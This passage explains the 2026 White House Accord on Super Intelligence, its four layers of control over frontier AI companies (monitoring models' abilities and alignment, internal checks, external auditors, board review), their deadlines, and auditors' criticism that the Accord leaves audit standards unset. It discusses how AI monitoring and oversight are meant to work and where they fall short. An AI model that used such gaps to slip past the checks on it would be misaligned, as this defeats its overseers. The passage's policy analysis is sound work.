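These questions have become urgent because six companies must soon find auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out. On 3 December, the companies and the government met and set dates for these controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

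| Layer | What the companies agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
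| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord describes the auditor's job as checking a company's controls, which is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. An auditor might confirm that a company's monitoring flags every hacking attempt it is designed to flag, without asking whether the company is monitoring for the right things. The White House's December statement describes the job more broadly as monitoring model safety, and the companies' contracts will probably determine which description applies.

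The Accord sets no technical standards for what auditors must test and names no auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It is not legally binding and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

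Auditors have pointed out the gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would protect the public and keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both could profit from stricter rules, but their concern is reasonable. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and no rule sets how thorough an audit must be, a quick, lenient auditor can charge less.

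Some of the missing rules may come from legislation. California recently passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, Illinois requires safety audits, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluation. For now, the companies are due to have auditors in place a month before the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. The first board reviews, due by the end of January, may rest on only a few weeks of an auditor's work.
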